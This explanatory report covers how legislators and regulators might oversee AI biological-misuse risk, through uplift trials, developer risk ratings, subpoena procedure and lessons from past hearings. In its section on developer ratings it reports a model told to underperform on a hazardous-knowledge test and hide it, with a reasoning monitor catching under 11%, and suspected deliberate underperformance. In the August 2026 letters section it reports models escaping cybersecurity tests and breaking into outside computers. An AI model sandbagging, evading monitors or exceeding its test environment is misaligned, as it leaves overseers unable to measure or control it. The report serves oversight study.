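# Government inspection of AI laboratories and executive testimony as checks on biological misuse

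## What overseers need to know about biological misuse, and who has the information

Biological misuse of artificial intelligence is the use of an AI model to help obtain, make or release a harmful organism or toxin. Governments worry most about models from frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Although they are called laboratories, these companies usually have no biology laboratory of their own. They have most of the information about what their models could do for someone who wanted a biological weapon, and legislators and regulators depend largely on what the companies tell them.

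Two legal tools could reduce that dependence. A legislature can order a company's leaders to testify, which produces a named person's account of what he or she knew and did. A regulator, if the law allows it, can send inspectors to examine premises, records, staff or models directly, without needing the company's consent. An audit, by comparison, provides the opinion of an independent private body, which is often paid by the company it examines.

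Much of the outside checking of AI models today fits none of these definitions well, because it happens at the developer's invitation. This can be true even when the tester is a government body. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tested how far human overseers could follow the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test results released with the model, reports that the institute had limited time and could not complete one group of its tests.

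### One set of weights, several products

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The company adds model safeguards: training that makes the model refuse certain requests, filters that block dangerous questions and answers, monitoring of accounts, and checks on who the customer is. It can loosen or tighten many of these without changing the weights, so two products with different names may be the same model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the two products in the title are the same model with different levels of safeguards, and only vetted users get Mythos. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a product for biologists that runs on the weights of GPT-6 Astra and refuses less, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas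 de riesgo* (2026).

A test of the public product therefore measures the model's weights and safeguards together. A thief who copied the weights would have the model without the filters, monitoring and account checks.

### Uplift, and the one large trial

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the internet and other ordinary sources. Suppose 100 people who have never made bread attempt a sourdough loaf with cookbooks, videos and a search engine, and 20 succeed. Another 100 use the same sources plus a chatbot, and 30 succeed. The chatbot has raised the success rate by half, a ratio of 1.5. If only 20 of the second group had succeeded, the uplift would be zero, no matter how well the chatbot did on a written exam about bread.

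Experts disagree about how much AI models help someone build a biological weapon. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that successful biological attacks are extremely rare, and that people with the motive seldom have the expertise. AI might narrow that gap. Nobody had yet carried out an AI-enabled attack, so the experts in the article were arguing largely from theory.

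The best experimental evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a physical laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three tasks that made up the core sequence, a difference well within chance.

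That result is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they afterwards pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI modestly hindering people, having no effect, or more than doubling their success. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even on tasks it finished no more often.

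Other limits could make the trial overstate or understate the risk. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. (AI executives addressed one part of this process, the screening of DNA orders, in a letter of June 2026.) The models dated from mid-2025, several generations ago, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their figures as a worst case. The trial makes it unlikely that those models turned novices into competent virologists, but it provides little more than a baseline for the models of late 2026.

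### How the developers rate their own models

OpenAI rates its models under its own Preparedness Framework. A model is High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High in September 2026. The model scored 56% on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, against an estimated 31% for a strong expert, and it passed OpenAI's thresholds on three of the four tests for High. It passed none of the four current tests for Critical. OpenAI calls the High rating precautionary and says its tests give a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since better prompting or further training could improve its performance.

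Refusals complicate the scoring. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to avoid underestimating the model, which raises the score to 90%. GPT-Rosalind-6 later provided a rare test of the same weights with fewer refusals. It scored 78%, or 85% with refusals counted as correct, according to Infobae. The weights' real ability on this test is probably between 78% and 85%, a range that includes OpenAI's 80% threshold. Astra's 63% alone would have suggested an ability well below that threshold.

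OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, nearly two months after scrapping the model's predecessor, GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI again rated the model High in biology, and says it has begun preparing for one that crosses Critical. Its own tests showed little change since GPT-6 Astra, but the outside testers disagreed with one another. The testing firm Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio, a non-profit, found both gains and losses, as the commentator thezvi recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes the verdict of two experts in pandemic science, who tried a version without safeguards and judged it weak at devising new threats.

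Some of that conflict may come from the tests themselves. Running a simulated laboratory, as one of Sequitur's tests required, is a different skill from inventing a threat. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and underperformed on purpose. This is conjecture, but OpenAI's earlier work makes it hard to dismiss. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately bad answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried this on its own, which makes a low score weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

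Anthropic uses two levels of its own. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at CB-1 and below CB-2, called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating "with some uncertainty". Mythos 5.1 is no longer the company's newest model, as Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 under 9 November.

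Outsiders have examined parts of this. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off its biology filters, and the testers found an earlier OpenAI model highly capable on all their biology benchmarks, which supports OpenAI's caution about capability. Anthropic's claim to be below CB-2 has drawn more criticism. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by outside researchers, urges the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to conduct independent risk assessments. The newest automated CB-2 test the researchers know of dates from May 2026.

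Fully independent evidence is scarce, partly because the field is small. Two of the novice trial's funders each had a representative on its advisory board, though without authority over the design. One of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' own association. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These ties don't show bias, but they mean that a committee looking for an expert with no tie to the companies may have few to choose from.

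### Six questions

An overseer who wants to go beyond the published ratings needs answers to six questions. The company holds most of the records.

1. What can the model do with its safeguards off? The way to find out is a safeguards-off test, ideally joined to a trial like Hong's in which people attempt harmless laboratory work with and without the model. Only the developer can supply the version to test, unless it has published the weights or somebody has stolen them. It also holds the full results of its own tests, while outside testers hold theirs. Some secrecy here is reasonable: the two pandemic scientists kept the details of their GPT-6.2 work within the testing group because publication could itself draw attention to dangerous ideas. An official would need a secure way to read such a report.

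2. How well do the safeguards hold? Outsiders can answer part of this with ordinary access. SecureBio puts 542 expert-written prompts, from benign to highest-risk, to models from ten developers, and SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that answers change after release. In early November one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to 57%. Companies also change the rules deliberately. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. An August revision cut the number of biology queries diverted to another model by about 85% in testing, while dual-use topics such as virology stayed restricted, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. Officials can test covertly, posing as ordinary customers, as the US Congress's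 watchdog has done with chatbots. The company alone has the history of filter changes, the rate at which its filters miss known dangerous requests, and the list of bypasses its testers found.

3. Who may use the model without them, or with fewer of them? OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users for access to advanced capabilities, as The Irish Times reported in *Artificial intelligence* (2026). For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI asks an organisation to show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use and control over access; government bodies have a separate route. The answer lies in the approval files, the list of accounts with each setting, and the company's rules for its own staff. Approved customers hold some of it too, because they must decide which of their employees may log in.

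4. How well are the weights protected? An inspector would want an inventory of every copy, the logs of who opened them, and the results of attempts by hired testers to steal them. The company and its cloud providers have these. OpenAI says that it encrypts saved copies of Astra and has tightened access. Anthropic has postponed the training of its next model from November to January, partly to protect weights better, a step that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described as precautionary and unconnected to any incident, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. The public cannot tell how large a weakness the delay is meant to fix. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on weight security, but the public version is redacted.

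5. What attempts at misuse has the company seen and reported? Account logs, investigators' case files and any referrals to the authorities would answer this. The company holds all of them, though an agency that received a referral has its own copy. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed about 35 research efforts of possible concern over 30 days of activity, and five case studies of working scientists who had hidden the purpose of their research, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Anthropic could not be certain that any of them intended harm. It banned the accounts, and the biological cases involved models older than Fable and Mythos, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. The count of 35 depends on Anthropic's own idea of what is concerning and on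 what its monitoring caught. Without the underlying logs, nobody outside can tell whether a rival that reports nothing has had no such users or has not looked.

6. What did the company's leaders know, and what did they decide? The records are minutes, risk memoranda, drafts of the ratings, messages and written objections from staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names two bodies that matter here, an internal Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It says only that the first "may" review the company's safety determinations and the second may oversee them. Whether they did so for a particular model, what evidence they saw and whether anyone disagreed are matters of fact. Documents can settle some of them. For the rest, an overseer has to ask the people who were in the meetings.

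## Compelling executives to testify, from request letter to contempt

The US Congress can force the head of an AI company to answer questions under oath. The Constitution does not mention this power, but the Supreme Court treats it as part of making laws. In practice it belongs to whichever party controls the chamber. Committees usually start with a letter and escalate only if the company resists, and many disputes end in a negotiated appearance.

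### The steps in Congress

Committees can skip steps, and no rule fixes most of the times below, which are rough.

| Step | Who decides | Usual time | What the witness risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request letter | Any member can write; a chair writes for the committee | About two weeks to reply | Bad publicity; prosecution for lying to a committee inquiry |
| Voluntary hearing | The chair and the witness agree a date | Several weeks | Prosecution for false statements, or for perjury if under oath |
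| Transcribed interview: closed questioning, recorded word for word, usually without an oath | The chair and the witness agree terms | Several weeks | Prosecution for false statements |
| Deposition: closed questioning under oath | The chair, in most House committees; Senate committees differ | One to several weeks | Perjury; contempt if the witness defies an order to attend |
| Subpoena: a legal order to testify or hand over documents | The chair alone, or the committee by vote | One to four weeks | Contempt |
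| Contempt vote: a finding that the witness has unlawfully defied Congress | The committee, then the full House or Senate | Weeks to months | Referral to prosecutors |
| Prosecution | The Justice Department and a grand jury | Months to years | One to twelve months in prison and a fine of up to $100,000 |
| Civil suit | The full chamber, then a judge | Months to years | A court order, with fines or jail for disobeying it |

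Under federal law, a witness who deliberately tells a material lie to a committee's investigation faces up to five years in prison, even if the lie is in an unsworn interview or a letter. Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying in a written statement to two intelligence committees. The law applies to investigations under the authority of a committee or other office of Congress, so it probably does not cover a company's reply to members who write on their own behalf. Perjury has the same maximum sentence but requires an oath.

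Neither offence is easy to prove against a careful witness. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads, and that the questioner has to press an evasive witness for a direct answer. If a witness claims not to remember something, prosecutors must show that the witness did remember it. A committee therefore has good reason to get the minutes and messages before it questions the people who wrote them.

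Committee staff can question a witness for hours in a transcribed interview or a deposition, rather than in the five-minute turns of a public House hearing. A witness at a voluntary interview can decline a question or walk out, but a witness who does so under subpoena risks contempt.

Courts rarely block a congressional subpoena in advance. The Supreme Court held in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) that members of Congress are immune from lawsuits over subpoenas in a legitimate inquiry. A witness who thinks a subpoena is unlawful therefore usually has to defy it and challenge its legality later.

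Contempt can move quickly through Congress. In 2024 the Senate voted unanimously to hold Ralph de la Torre, chief executive of the hospital company Steward Health Care, in criminal contempt two months after subpoenaing him. It was the Senate's first criminal contempt vote in more than 50 years. After a contempt vote, the case goes to the US attorney for Washington, who works for the Justice Department. The contempt statute requires the US attorney to put the case to a grand jury, but the department has long claimed that it can choose whether to do so. The House found four Trump allies in contempt during its inquiry into the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021, and the department charged only two.

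One of the two was Steve Bannon. The House voted to hold him in contempt four weeks after his subpoena, and a grand jury indicted him three weeks after that. A jury convicted him in July 2022, but he did not begin his four months in prison until July 2024, and the committee never got his testimony.

A civil suit is a better way to get evidence. A 1978 law lets the Senate ask a federal court to order a private person to comply with a subpoena, and the Senate used it against Carl Ferrer, chief executive of the classified-advertising site Backpage. A subcommittee subpoenaed company records in October 2015. The Senate voted 96–0 to sue in March 2016, and a judge ordered Ferrer to comply that August. The subcommittee got documents, but when Ferrer appeared in January 2017, he invoked his right against self-incrimination. The House has no equivalent statute, so it must authorise its own lawsuit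 and persuade a court to hear it.

Each chamber can also arrest a defiant witness and hold him or her itself. Neither has done so since the 1930s.

### Legislative purpose, self-incrimination and secrets

A committee's questions must serve a valid legislative purpose, meaning they must bear on something Congress could pass a law about. The Supreme Court set a generous standard in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), after the brother of a former attorney general refused to appear before a Senate investigation of the Justice Department. Although the Senate was not considering a particular bill, the Court upheld its power to compel him because a legislature needs information to legislate well.

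Later cases added limits. John Watkins, a union organiser, told the House Un-American Activities Committee about his own past but would not name people who had left the Communist movement. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court overturned his conviction because the committee had not made clear how its questions related to the subject of its inquiry. It added that Congress has no power to expose people for the sake of exposure. Two years later, in *Barenblatt v. United States*, the Court voted five to four to uphold the conviction of a former college teacher who had refused to answer the same committee's questions. The majority found the questions relevant and judged that the government's interest outweighed the witness's freedom of association.

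*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) created a stricter test for subpoenas of a sitting president's personal papers. A company executive could not rely on that test, but the Court also repeated that Congress may not use subpoenas to enforce the law or to put someone on trial.

An inquiry into biological misuse should meet this standard easily. Congress could require safeguards-off tests or set security rules for weights, and it needs facts to do either well. A committee should state this purpose in writing when it opens the inquiry. Its legal position would be weaker if the chair announced that the aim was to prove a particular executive had committed a crime.

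The Fifth Amendment lets witnesses refuse to give answers that could help convict them. It protects people, not companies, so an AI company cannot cite it to withhold corporate records. A committee can overcome a witness's refusal by obtaining immunity, which takes a two-thirds committee vote and a court order. Prosecutors then cannot use the testimony, or anything they learn from it, against the witness. This can make a later conviction harder to secure. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified with immunity in 1987, and an appeals court later set aside his convictions because his testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial.

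Trade secrets give a company no general right to refuse a committee's demands. Committees also claim that they may decide whether to respect attorney-client privilege, although the Court in *Mazars* assumed that witnesses keep it. These disputes rarely reach a judge because the two sides usually make a deal. For example, staff may read documents without taking copies, or the committee may hear the evidence in closed session. The company has good reason to bargain, since nobody can sue members of Congress for what they reveal in legislative proceedings.

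Legal advice may be a bigger obstacle than trade secrets to getting testimony from AI companies. If outside lawyers investigated an incident, the company could claim that their findings are confidential.

### The letters of August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got out of cybersecurity tests and broken into other organisations' computers. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, responded by leading three letters. In one, 19 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath.

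In another letter, 29 members asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 23 numbered questions and set a deadline of 24 August, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. They asked when OpenAI could have halted the incident, how often in the past year its internally deployed models had taken unauthorised action, and what the company still did not know. The third letter, to Anthropic, had 22 signatories according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* and 23 according to MeriTalk.

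Casar's party was in the minority, so its members could not call a hearing or issue a subpoena. Johnson and the Republican chairs controlled those decisions, and Johnson's spokesman did not respond when MeriTalk asked for comment. At that point the only committee to have made a formal request was the House Homeland Security Committee, which had asked Altman for a briefing on 3 August.

Both companies answered in part, and neither released the logs that the members wanted. On 2 September Casar called both replies insufficient and asked for more by 15 September (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). He said that Anthropic had not fully answered most of its questions, including how often an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised environment. This is Casar's own judgement, but he published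 the replies, so others can assess them. The letters did achieve something, since Casar says that OpenAI's reply revealed significant security errors. But the companies chose what to leave out, and the members could do little except write again. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a model paused until independent oversight existed (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026).

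A letter from the majority is more serious because the majority can follow it with a subpoena. On 9 September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry through a subcommittee he chairs, with 16 detailed questions and a demand for documents by 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details. Like Casar's letter, his could not itself compel an answer.

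### How Jensen Huang came to testify

In November, three Republican chairs showed how quickly such a threat can work. They had questions about chip exports and national security for Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips most frontier AI laboratories use. Huang sat for a day-long interview 27 days after the first letter.

On 4 November, Brian Mast of the Foreign Affairs Committee, John Moolenaar of the select committee on China and Rick Crawford of the Intelligence Committee asked for a briefing. On 10 November, Mast said he was ready to issue a subpoena if Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang did not respond by the next day, according to ABC News' *House Republicans consider issuing subpoena to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

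On 12 November, a day after speaking to Nvidia's staff, the chairs went further and asked Huang for a transcribed interview on 1 December. They gave him until 8 p.m. on 13 November to accept in writing "or a subpoena will be issued", as quoted by the news agency IANS (2026). They also warned that a subpoena would compel testimony "in a format of the committee's choosing", according to CBS News' *Ex-Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang agrees to testify as Congress raises concerns*. If Huang refused, he might therefore have to testify at a public hearing instead of a closed interview.

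The deadline passed while negotiations continued. Huang accepted the following week, and Nvidia's general counsel agreed to appear on 2 December. Huang had resigned as chief executive on 11 November and returned to the job before the interview, but Congress could have subpoenaed him throughout, because it can subpoena a former executive as readily as a current one.

The interview lasted nearly 12 hours, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). Huang then testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, and the House committees released their nearly 300-page transcript the next day. The committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang said ‘I do not recall’ 138 times*. ABP Live's *‘I Made 1st Move On Alice’* reports that Huang was under oath, which would be unusual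 for a transcribed interview, but the law on false statements applied whether or not he was.

The threat of a subpoena brought Huang before the committees within a month, but overseers have no similar remedy when a witness says he cannot remember. Records can fill some of the gaps if they still exist, but Huang told the committees that he routinely deleted messages. An overseer's first letter to an AI company should therefore ask it to preserve its records. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general made that demand of OpenAI over the summer's hacking incident.

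The majority also decides who asks the questions and what the public sees. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, complained that Crawford had left that committee out of the interview. The committee's own session with Huang was due the following week. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, wanted a public hearing as well. Closed questioning makes more sense for biological misuse than for most subjects, but a committee could not safely publish the whole transcript three days later. A biosecurity expert would have to read it first.

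### What changes on 3 January 2027

Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats take control of both chambers, and of the power to subpoena, when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Members who could only write letters in August will then be able to vote for subpoenas. Delia Ramirez, who led the letter to the Speaker with Casar, wants to chair the oversight subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats have also considered a select committee on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Responsibility for biological misuse is currently split among committees on health, science, security and intelligence, so a single committee whose founding resolution included biology would have a clearer right to ask about it.

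House subpoenas lapse at the end of each Congress, and the new chairs have to reissue any they want to keep. The Senate regards itself as a continuing body, so its subpoenas can remain in force.

The Justice Department will still answer to President Trump, who has called for the congressional hearings on Huang to end. If Congress held an AI executive in contempt and the administration sided with the executive, the US attorney could decline to prosecute. The Senate's civil procedure needs no prosecutor, but it could take most of a year, as it did with Backpage, and a frontier AI laboratory can release several models in that time.

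Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who will chair the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, has said that one of her first hearings will be about AI risks. Her announcement followed a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, whose undercover investigators got attack plans from four leading chatbots in less than 12 hours each. The plans concerned explosives and the electrical grid, not biology, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026).

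Hassan gave more detail in an interview for NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026). She plans to hold hearings with experts and then pursue a law that would stop companies from releasing a new model until it is clear that its safeguards would prevent such misuse. She also wants companies to report to law enforcement anyone who tries to manipulate models in this way. She did not say whether she would call chief executives or use subpoenas.

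Her committee could do both. Under its recent rules, the chair can issue a subpoena unless the senior minority member objects within 72 hours, and the committee can vote to override an objection. Its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which pursued Backpage, has allowed its chair to issue subpoenas alone. Each new Congress can change these rules.

### Which calls concern biological weapons

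Most of the demands for testimony or documents in 2026 came out of the hacking incidents, including Casar's letters and Hawley's inquiry. So did the demand that came closest to inspection, Senator Chris Van Hollen's request that OpenAI give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*. In September, ten representatives from both parties wrote to House leaders about the same incidents, seeking legislation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

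The politicians who named biological weapons asked for other things. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on the same day as Casar. He asked for a pause in development, citing a study in *Science* on using AI to create new viruses and warning of bioweapons that could kill tens of millions of people, according to Common Dreams' *'It Is Not Too Late to Avoid Disaster'*. Van Hollen later called bioweapons and cyberattacks a "very urgent matter" and asked for legislation, according to CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action*. Senator Amy Klobuchar has been working on a bill on nuclear and biological threats that would require developers to work with government experts to test their models.

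As of early December 2026, no public proposal appears to call for both sworn testimony and inspection on biological grounds. A hearing about hacking could still address some biological concerns, since the security of model weights matters to both subjects. But a witness could use the Court's decision in *Watkins* to argue against questions outside the stated topic. A committee that wants to ask about virology tests should therefore include biological misuse in the scope of its inquiry from the start.

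### Britain and Australia

A select committee of Britain's House of Commons can order people in the UK to attend and produce papers. If they refuse, it can only report them to the full House, which last fined anyone in 1666 and last imprisoned anyone in 1880. In April 2019 the House found Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, in contempt for refusing to give evidence and formally admonished him, but by the end of July he was the prime minister's chief adviser. Other witnesses care more about their reputation. Rupert Murdoch, for example, appeared five days after a committee summoned him in July 2011.

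The leaders of Google DeepMind work in London, where a British committee can order them to appear. Altman and Amodei are in California, so they would have to come voluntarily unless they were already visiting Britain. In November 2018 a Commons committee used its powers on a visiting American businessman, sending Parliament's serjeant at arms to his London hotel and making him hand over internal Facebook documents.

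Australia's parliament has clearer penalties. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, either house can jail a person for up to six months, or fine a person up to A$5,000 and a company up to A$25,000, without a prosecutor. The fine would be negligible for a frontier AI laboratory, and neither house has jailed anyone since 1955, but the threat of contempt can still put pressure on a witness. In April 2024 the chair of a Senate inquiry into supermarket prices warned Brad Banducci, the chief executive of Woolworths, that he could be in contempt if he kept avoiding a question about the company's return on equity.

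Witnesses in Britain and Australia have less right to silence than Americans do. A committee can insist on an answer that might incriminate witnesses, because the courts cannot use the answer against them. Governments seldom have a majority in the Australian Senate, so opposition parties can often combine to summon an executive, which Casar and his colleagues could not do in August. Like a British committee, the Senate cannot compel an executive to come from California.

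## What to ask executives, and what past hearings found out

Executives seldom tell a hearing anything damaging that investigators could not already prove. The hearings that established the most facts came late in an investigation, after staff had collected documents and questioned the people who did the work. Members who questioned chief executives without this groundwork mostly got prepared statements and opinions.

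### The tobacco executives

On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies testified together before Henry Waxman's House health subcommittee. Three weeks earlier David Kessler, who ran the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had told the same subcommittee that the companies might be controlling nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted.

The transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco* shows that six of the seven executives brought a colleague responsible for research, and that Waxman also swore in the colleagues who would testify. Each executive had about ten minutes for a prepared statement, and two had five minutes more, so members might wait 80 minutes to ask a question. William Campbell of Philip Morris used his statement to deny that the company manipulated nicotine. He cited an FDA visit to its factory, made at the company's invitation, as evidence of good faith.

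Asked about addiction, Campbell said "I believe nicotine is not addictive", and the other six said the same. But all the executives acknowledged that blending different tobaccos could change the concentration of nicotine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994). Under pressure, they also agreed to hand over their animal research, notes and internal memoranda. When James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds refused to include trade secrets, Waxman threatened him with a subpoena.

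The subcommittee asked its best question too early to use the strongest evidence. Within days, leaked documents from Brown & Williamson, one of the seven companies, appeared to contradict the testimony, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Execs Get Cool Reception at House Hearing*. One was a 1963 memo in which the company's general counsel wrote that it was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". If members had had that memo on 14 April, they could have asked Brown & Williamson's chief whether he had read it and when the company had changed its position.

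In June, Kessler told the subcommittee that Brown & Williamson had developed a tobacco plant with unusually high nicotine. When FDA investigators first asked, company officials had denied breeding tobacco for its nicotine level. The investigators then found a Brazilian patent and customs papers, and the company admitted to having millions of pounds of the tobacco in American warehouses.

Four years later, in January 1998, five new chief executives testified to the full House committee, and four of them said that smoking could be called addictive. Nautilus' *The First Time Tobacco Executives Admitted Smoking Is Bad for You* (2026) describes this as their first acknowledgement of the health risks under oath. The change came from the companies' circumstances rather than from better questioning. They wanted Congress to approve a $368.5 billion legal settlement, which denial could have jeopardized,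 and they had already given 30 million pages of internal documents to lawyers for the state of Minnesota, which made denial implausible.

### Hearings that came after the documents

In June 2014, scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, sent anthrax samples they wrongly believed were dead to colleagues in less protected laboratories. Dozens of employees faced possible exposure, though none fell ill. When the CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, testified to a House subcommittee on 16 July, members already had the CDC's own report and the findings of inspectors from the Department of Agriculture. The inspectors had reported unlocked refrigerators and the use of resealable plastic bags to move samples.

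Frieden could hardly deny any of this, and he accepted that the CDC had missed a pattern in earlier accidents. The head of the laboratory resigned the following week. The inspectors and the CDC's internal inquiry had already found the facts, and the hearing added the director's public acceptance of what they meant.

The hearing also showed that questioning the person at the top has a limit, because that person may not know what their staff know. Frieden had only just learned of another accident, a shipment contaminated with a dangerous bird flu virus, about six weeks after some of his staff knew of it. If a committee had asked him in June about other recent accidents of this kind, he could have honestly given a wrong answer.

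A House subcommittee on the coronavirus pandemic prepared similarly for Peter Daszak, president of EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had passed US research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Staff questioned him in a closed transcribed interview in November 2023, and members questioned him in public on 1 May 2024. By then they had grant files and emails to compare with his answers. For example, Daszak said EcoHealth had filed a progress report late because a government website had locked it out. The National Institutes of Health, which had awarded the grant, checked its system and found no evidence of a lockout.

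Two weeks after the public hearing, the Department of Health and Human Services suspended EcoHealth's federal funding. In January 2025 it barred EcoHealth and Daszak from such funding for five years. Daszak disputed the allegations. The department based its case on records: the progress report, which was almost two years late; a research result that EcoHealth should have reported at once; and laboratory notebooks that the government had requested and never received. Officials had known about much of this for years, so the hearing probably prompted them to act more than it provided new evidence. It could not obtain the notebooks, which were in Wuhan.

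### Three Mile Island

A presidential commission conducted the most thorough of these inquiries, after a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. President Jimmy Carter appointed 12 commissioners, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, and Congress gave them subpoena power. Their staff took more than 150 depositions, and the commission reported in October.

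Its investigators found that 18 months before the accident, a valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. In February 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues in a memo that the same mistake could damage the reactor's fuel in other circumstances. He proposed new instructions for operators, but the company had not sent them out by the time of the accident 13 months later.

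With the memos in hand, the commission could question one recipient after another about why nothing had happened. It also heard from the operators. A light on their control panel had gone out when the system signalled the valve to close, and they assumed the valve had closed. A chief executive could have testified at length about the company's commitment to safety without mentioning the memos or the light.

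Kemeny was investigating an accident that had already happened, so his staff knew where to look. He also had six months and a large staff. An inquiry into biological misuse of an AI model may lack these advantages, but it can still use his method by choosing one decision, such as the release of a particular model, and following the paperwork through everyone who handled it.

### AI executives before legislators

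In his first testimony to Congress, on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee under oath that AI could go "quite wrong", and he proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that making companies get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. Both statements were opinions about policy, so neither could be perjury.

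Sam Altman's factual answers depended on their wording. He said that OpenAI was not training what would become GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. Nothing public contradicts this, but it did not rule out training other models under other names. He also said that he had no equity in OpenAI, and later acknowledged a small indirect stake through investment funds. A question about "any direct or indirect financial interest" would have left less room for that omission.

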